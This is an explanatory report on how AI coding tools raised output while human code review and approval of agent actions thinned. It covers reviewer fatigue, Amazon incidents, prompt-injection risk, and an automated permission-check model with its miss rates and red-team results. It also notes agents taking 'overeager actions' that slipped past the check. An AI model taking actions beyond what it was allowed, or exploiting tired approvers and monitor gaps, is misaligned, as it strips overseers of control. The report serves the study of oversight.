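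To estimate the effect of AI, they compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person began using it. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone, such as pressure from the target.

Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. By the main estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, and company-wide changes accounted for the rest. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one indistinguishable from zero. The uncertainty matters less for review, because reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests whatever had caused them.

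Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Developers were active about 15 days a month, up from 14, so longer hours could not have made up the difference.

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The table applies the study's percentages to these two totals, and the resulting counts are approximate.

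| Human review | Share at start | Share at end | Number at start | Number at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests in total, but only because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold. AI tools checked many of these, since the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

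A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely and found nothing to add. Nobody measured how many minutes reviewers spent, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The reviewer in the example above would have gone from 51 seconds per line to 14.

He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as written by AI drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, so reviewers were not approving AI's code more readily than people's. Scrutiny fell because more of the company's work, whether written by AI or people, bypassed careful review. Careful review itself stayed slow. In 2026, one in ten pull requests that received a written comment took more than about 73 hours from start to finish, compared with 63 hours before output rose sharply.

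Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public projects of 224 organizations and found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time. The comment rate for code with no trace of AI fell to the rate for AI's code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than pull requests from people. The paper interprets this as a sign of more active review. The two results are compatible, because AI's code can get as much attention as other code while both get less than they used to.

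### What flat revert rates show

Lighter review did not visibly damage the company's code. Developers still merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after merging AI's code than after merging other code, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature. They were busier overall, and there was no sign that a larger share of their effort went to fixing bugs.

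This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If reviewers had let through a lot of code that plainly did not work, someone would have had to undo it. The merge rate is weaker evidence, because it can stay high while the code gets worse if reviewers become more lenient.

Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting the code. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and nobody reverts code merely because it will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues had no records of defects or outages, and they say they cannot rule out a decline in quality.

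The number of faults can also grow while the rate stays stable. If 1% of pull requests are faulty both before and after the number of pull requests rises to 3.1 times its earlier level, the number of faulty ones rises by the same factor. And if thinner review caused one extra disaster in every 100,000 pull requests, the revert rate would hardly move. A flat revert rate is therefore not enough to tell whether the company had more review than it needed or used up a margin that no serious error had yet tested.

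### How people approve an agent's actions

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if 999 in 1,000 were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they are willing to refuse, although plans may be wrong more often than commands are dangerous.

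Anthropic also tested this directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. But the drop in refusals within sessions resembles the fading attention of safety drivers in self-driving cars.

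In a survey described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 130 of 203 developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A company therefore cannot assume that its careful code reviewers also check an agent's actions carefully.

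*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, points out that a permission request shows the command but not its effect. Someone who lets an agent run a routine-looking setup script has approved whatever it contains. Some users face hundreds of requests in a session and switch them off.

Pressure from an employer can also lead people to approve an agent's work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and the need to deliver, not growing trust. Tools that learn from past approvals could therefore treat a tired person's clicks as lasting permission.

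Code reviewers seem to develop the same habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed agents' pull requests. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least 5 percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve and the rest less likely. The study found that the pattern of comments fitted habit better than earned trust, though trust could explain part of the shift.

### Amazon adds a second person

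In December 2025, a fault interrupted Cost Explorer in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions. The service shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times blamed an AI coding tool. Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error, because someone had set access permissions wrongly, and that this could have caused the same trouble with any tool or with none. It said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It still added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access", which requires a second person to review access to live systems.

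GeekWire reported that the newspaper and Amazon also disagreed about whether a second incident had occurred. Even on Amazon's account, the new rule makes sense for AI tools, because an agent with a permission it should not have can use it many times before anyone notices.

A dispute that is harder to resolve arose the following month, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior vice president Dave Treadwell planned to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers using AI. It said that AI had written none of the code involved and had played a part in only one incident, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn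 from an outdated internal wiki.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an internal note, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The company has confirmed tighter sign-off only for the December incident. The wiki case also shows a limit of human approval, because the person who made the final decision relied on the AI tool to make it.

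### No successful attack so far

Security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies using AI are repeating the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA (essay quoted in Willison 2025, a software developer's blog post). Language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker can plant text for them to read, yet companies let them take actions with serious consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax their checks or drop human oversight. Rehberger thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

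NASA's run of safe flights was weak evidence about the seals, but each flight at least put them under load. A year without a prompt injection attack may be even weaker evidence, because perhaps nobody tried one. Attackers can also wait until agents have access to something worth stealing.

The best reply is that the human check was never very good, and that automated ones may be better. Since 14 August 2026, most new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used a separate AI model to judge risky actions. This model receives the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes to run. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the model to allow a risky action. It also withholds the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. In the test with 1,053 dangerous commands, the automated check blocked 937,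 or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic reported these figures for its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run longer. The check did less well on real incidents, missing 17% of 52 overeager actions in an earlier evaluation. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the misses, the check usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

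The comparison also depends on what counts as human review. Anthropic compared its automated check with people hurriedly clicking through requests, which is the realistic alternative for most users. But a rule that a person approves every action is meant to ensure careful attention. Anthropic acknowledged that for anyone who does examine every action, the automated check is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

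More output can cancel the safety gain from automated review. People missed 910 of the dangerous commands and the automated check missed 116, so if agents attempted nearly eight times as many dangerous commands, about as many would get past the automated check as got past human reviewers. Agents that no longer stop to ask for approval can run for hours, and a company can run many at once.

Rehberger's warning also applies to the automated check, since it is itself a language model. Anthropic reports that an outside firm made 720 prompt injection attempts against Anthropic's newest models with the check switched on, and none succeeded. By the formula for failure-free tests, this result rules out a success rate above about 0.4%, but only for attacks like those in the test. The firm had tuned its attacks against an older model, and a real attacker could tune them against the current one. Without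 the check, the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the check adds.

Companies can also use automation to free up reviewers' time. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes need no human reviewer. *Habituation at the Gate* suggests rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. If automated tools handled 22 of the 42 changes in the earlier example, the reviewer could again spend 30 minutes on each of the other 20, but the company would be relying on having chosen the right 22 to automate.
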